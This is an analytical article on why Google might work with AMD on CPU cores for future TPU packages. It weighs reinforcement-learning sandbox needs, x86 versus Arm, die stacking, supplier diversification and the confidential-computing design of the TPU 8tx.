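Separate CPU servers also make software failures and interruptions easier to handle. When a GPU process that generates text fails repeatedly, RollArt continues its attempts on other GPUs. DeepSeek regularly interrupts training jobs to free GPUs for other work. It used to run the program that controls each agent alongside the GPU job, so an interruption stopped that program even though the sandbox survived. The platform then had to reconstruct the attempt from a log of its commands.

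Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, DeepSeek moved the agents' control programs to its CPU platform. An interrupted job can now reconnect to its unfinished attempts, and the platform can free most of the paused sandboxes' memory in the meantime. This matters because the median sandbox lasts 15 to 17 minutes and 1% last more than three hours. If those sandboxes ran on CPU cores in the TPU package, the next job might need the same cores and memory. The operator would then have to leave part of the package occupied or save the sandboxes and restore them elsewhere.

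## Why would Google turn to AMD for CPU cores?

AMD is not the obvious supplier of CPU cores for a TPU package, because Google designs its own Arm-based server processor, Axion, and has used it as the host for the TPU 8t and 8i since April 2026. Google also has established design partners in Broadcom and MediaTek, and FundaAI reported in June that MediaTek was already adding a CPU tile to a TPU. AMD has more to offer if the cores have to run x86 sandboxes or Google wants to stack dies. But the best-documented reason for Google to hire AMD is unrelated to CPU cores and is that Google wants more suppliers.

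In April, Vahdat wrote that owning everything "from Axion host to accelerator" let Google save energy in ways that were impossible if the host CPU and accelerator were designed independently. That counts against using an off-the-shelf AMD processor, but less against using a CPU die that AMD and Google designed together for one package.

Google's TPUs worked with standard x86 processors up to Ironwood, but the TPU 8t and 8i moved to Axion. In August, Patrizio still wrote that Google's TPUs work with x86 processors, which made AMD look like a more natural choice.

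### Who does what in making a TPU

Google decides what a TPU contains and how the chips connect, and it writes the compiler. A design partner turns Google's plan into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and it supplies circuits it has already developed, such as fast links between chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies and packages them with HBM.

Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* says Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation. It also says TSMC makes both eighth-generation chips on its 3-nanometre process family, but heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says they use a 2-nanometre process, so even details of announced chips can be uncertain.

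| Company | Role in TPUs so far | What it could contribute to on-package CPU cores |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Architecture, software and Axion hosts | An Arm CPU die derived from Axion |
| Broadcom | Design partner, including for the TPU 8t | Layout, links and packaging |
| MediaTek | Reported design partner for the TPU 8i and Triggerfish | Layout and licensed Arm cores |
| AMD | Host CPUs for the v6e and TPU 8tx, and a rumoured v10 project | x86 cores and experience with stacked dies |
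| Intel | Host CPUs for the v5p and Ironwood | x86 cores, packaging and its own factories |

### x86 cores for existing sandboxes

Sandbox images that exist only for x86 could give AMD's cores an advantage over Axion's. Gibson reports that AMD, in its November announcement of the TPU 8tx, listed "x86 software compatibility" among the system's benefits and reinforcement learning among its uses. But AMD was marketing a host CPU and did not mention sandboxes.

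Vahdat and Lohmeyer recommended x86 machines for reward calculation, but those machines use both Intel and AMD processors, so the advice doesn't favour AMD in particular. In the same post, they claimed that Agent Sandbox on Axion, Google's Arm processor, gave up to 30% better price-performance than agent workloads on other large clouds, so Google evidently considers Arm suitable for many sandboxes.

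The instruction set matters much less if the on-package CPU cores only control the TPU, because they would run software that Google and its customers already run on Axion hosts. The case for x86 therefore depends on a server-class layout, with enough cores and memory to run sandboxes inside the package.

Even then, Google would have alternatives. It could run Arm images on Axion-derived cores and send x86-only tasks to separate servers. Translation software can also run x86 programs on Arm, but usually more slowly, so more correct answers could time out. Licensed Arm cores would have the same problem, but Google could avoid it by getting x86 cores from Intel.

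### Joining CPU and accelerator dies

AMD already makes small CPU dies that can go into larger packages. Its EPYC server processors combine dies of CPU cores with a central die for memory and other connections. One 8-core die like those in AMD's MI300A might be enough to control a TPU. Google's Axion is a complete server processor, so Google would probably need to develop a smaller die to use Axion's cores in the same way.

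AMD also has experience adapting its designs for customers. Its processors for Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox combine CPU cores and a GPU. 郑 (2026) reports in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密* that AMD's February deal with Meta includes semi-custom chips, which adapt a supplier's existing design for one customer. A TPU would be a bigger change for AMD because the accelerator would be Google's design.

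Patrizio cites another AMD partnership, which combines AMD's processors and accelerators with hardware from the AI chip company Cerebras. This shows that AMD is willing to work with another company's accelerator, but combining products in a system is much easier than putting their dies in one package.

MediaTek, an existing Google partner known for phone chips, worked with Nvidia on the combined Arm CPU and GPU in DGX Spark. Google could ask it to do similar work with licensed Arm cores. So AMD's experience is a weak explanation on its own, especially if MediaTek is already doing this for Triggerfish.

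Intel is another candidate. In September 2025 it agreed to make custom x86 server CPUs for Nvidia, and PC chips that combine x86 cores with Nvidia GPU chiplets. Google, AMD, Arm, Intel and TSMC helped found UCIe, an open standard for links between chiplets from different companies. A common link would make it easier for Google to choose a CPU die from any of them, but engineers would still have to design the power supply, cooling and software for each combination.

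### Stacking dies with SoIC

TSMC uses SoIC (System on Integrated Chips) to bond the copper contacts on one die directly to those on another, without the small solder bumps that usually connect stacked dies. This lets the contacts be much closer together. Reducing the spacing from 36 micrometres to 9, for example, fits (36/9)² = 16 times as many into the same area.

AMD has used this technology since 2022, when it began selling processors with an extra cache die bonded to the CPU cores. It later used stacking in the MI300 family. This experience supports SemiAnalysis's guess, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that AMD's packaging skills might attract Google. No other evidence ties SoIC to a TPU project with AMD.

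CPU cores that only control a TPU would not need such a dense connection, because they mainly send it instructions and small amounts of data. A link between neighbouring dies could easily carry that traffic, and Google already packages TPUs that way. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a TPU 8i with two compute dies and a separate chiplet that combines results from different cores. Google also announced the two-chip 8i Max without mentioning any help from AMD.

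Stacking would be more useful if the package had no room for a CPU die beside the others. AMD could stack the cores on a base die, as it did in MI300A, but heat from the lower die would have to escape through the one above. Extra CPU cores would make cooling harder when the CPU and TPU were both busy.

SoIC belongs to TSMC, so AMD does not control access to it. In December 2024, Broadcom announced its own platform for stacking dies in custom AI chips, and Intel has a stacking technology, Foveros. AMD can, however, offer years of experience making such products in large numbers, which could reduce delays and the number of faulty packages.

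### More designers and more bargaining power

Google has good reasons to add suppliers whether or not it wants CPU cores in the package. Tom's Hardware's article on the eighth-generation TPU cites an estimate by Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya that using MediaTek as well as Broadcom could reduce the cost per chip by up to 30%. The estimate is for two suppliers instead of one, so adding a third or fourth might save much less. heise also argues that dividing the work strengthens Google's negotiating position.

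TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) cites a report by the investment bank Macquarie that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, acknowledged losing part of the company's share of the TPU programme. But Broadcom's role is secure until at least 2031, according to a securities filing cited by Tom's Hardware.

Google's agreement to add Marvell as a supplier covers inference accelerators as well as controllers for storage, networks and memory, 郑 reports. Most of Google's right to buy Marvell shares vests in 240 instalments, one for each $500 million of revenue from custom products, so vesting all 240 would take $120 billion in revenue. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, told 郑's outlet, Yicai, that Google was mainly adding suppliers to support its growth and was not trying to replace Broadcom.

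Google may continue this strategy with its tenth-generation TPU. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, describes a larger role for MediaTek alongside other vendors. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU戰線展開 聯發科、超微、博通或許「並不互斥」* (2026) also suggests that MediaTek, AMD and Broadcom could all take part. If so, using AMD would not mean that Google had judged MediaTek and Broadcom unable to add CPU cores.

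AMD would add engineers but not factories, because it relies on TSMC for its most advanced chips, as Google's other design partners do. They all compete for packaging capacity. 郑 quotes a TrendForce estimate that Broadcom's share of capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main method of packaging AI chips, will rise from 13% to 22% in 2026. AMD could use some of its allocation for a TPU, but that would leave less for its own accelerators.

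Intel could help more with manufacturing because it has its own factories. *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) reported that Marvell would design a networking chip for a TPU that Intel would make on its 18A process. The report is unconfirmed and does not involve CPU cores, but such an arrangement might reduce Google's dependence on TSMC as well as on Broadcom.

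AMD also sells accelerators that compete with TPUs, a conflict of interest that Broadcom and MediaTek largely avoid. According to 郑, AMD agreed in July to supply AI chips to Anthropic, one of Google's main TPU customers, and promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google would have to decide how much of its future TPU design to show a competitor. It could limit the risk by buying a finished CPU die or packaging services and keeping the TPU's design to itself. The same concern would apply to Intel, which sells AI accelerators too.

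### What the TPU 8tx does and doesn't show

Google has already chosen an AMD CPU over Axion for one TPU system. In November, Google announced the TPU 8tx in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). It combines the existing TPU 8t chip with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors for confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on a network, but a program usually has to decrypt the data before using it. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, or SEV, keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted with a key that the server's operator can't read. According to TechRadar, SEV for the TPU 8tx also checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. These protections matter to customers who put valuable model weights on machines that another company runs.

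Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google's AI and computing infrastructure business, said customers needed confidence that their data and intellectual property would stay private, "even from the underlying infrastructure", according to Gibson. He said the combination of EPYC and the TPU provided that protection, but did not say why Google preferred EPYC to Axion.

TechRadar inferred the reason from Google's documentation of its confidential virtual machines. The supported machines include AMD processors with SEV and Intel processors with a similar feature, TDX, but no Axion machines. Adapting Axion would have meant building and checking a new security system. This explains the choice of x86 fairly well, but not the choice of AMD over Intel. AMD says in its announcement that Google's security experts had already examined the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth, which may explain why Google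 chose AMD.

ServeTheHome, as relayed by TechRadar, reported that Google chose AMD's older EPYC processor, Turin, because its PCIe 5.0 connection matched the TPU 8t's. The newer Venice supports PCIe 6.0 but would not have given the TPU any more bandwidth.

The TPU 8tx therefore shows that Google will use AMD CPUs when Axion lacks something customers need. A shortage of Arm sandbox images could create a similar need in reinforcement learning. But the system does not confirm the reported hybrid TPU, because its EPYC processors sit in separate sockets and TechRadar found nothing in the November announcements about AMD helping to design an accelerator.

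It even shows an advantage of discrete host CPUs, since Google could replace Axion with EPYC without designing a new TPU chip. Google credits its modular approach with delivering specialised versions in months instead of years, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of the new systems. If AMD's cores were inside the package, Google would have to develop another package to offer the same TPU with Axion.

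Confidential computing could still be a reason to put AMD cores in a later TPU. The cores would support SEV, AMD's form of confidential computing, and demand for it may grow as more customers install TPUs in their own data centres. This is an inference, and Google could more simply keep using discrete EPYC hosts or adopt newer Arm cores that support Arm's equivalent.

### A project without CPU cores

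AMD's rumoured project may have no on-package CPU cores at all. AMD might instead be helping to stack parts of an otherwise conventional TPU.

Extra memory is one plausible use. The TPU 8i has 384 MB of SRAM (fast on-chip memory), three times as much as Ironwood. SRAM takes up area that the matrix units could use, and it has shrunk more slowly than other circuits in recent manufacturing processes. A separate memory die, bonded to the compute die, would free some of that area and could use a cheaper process. The cache dies that AMD bonds to its CPUs hold 64 MB each, so six would match the TPU 8i's total. No source reports such a design, but it would use AMD's experience more directly than placing a small CPU die beside a TPU.

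The project could also involve connections between chips, one of the possibilities Tom's Hardware raised in August. Marvell's agreement covers network and memory controllers, so Google is willing to hire outside designers for the chips around the matrix units. Market talk of "a TPU project" could refer to one of those supporting chips. In that case, any CPU cores in the package could come from MediaTek, Google itself or another supplier.
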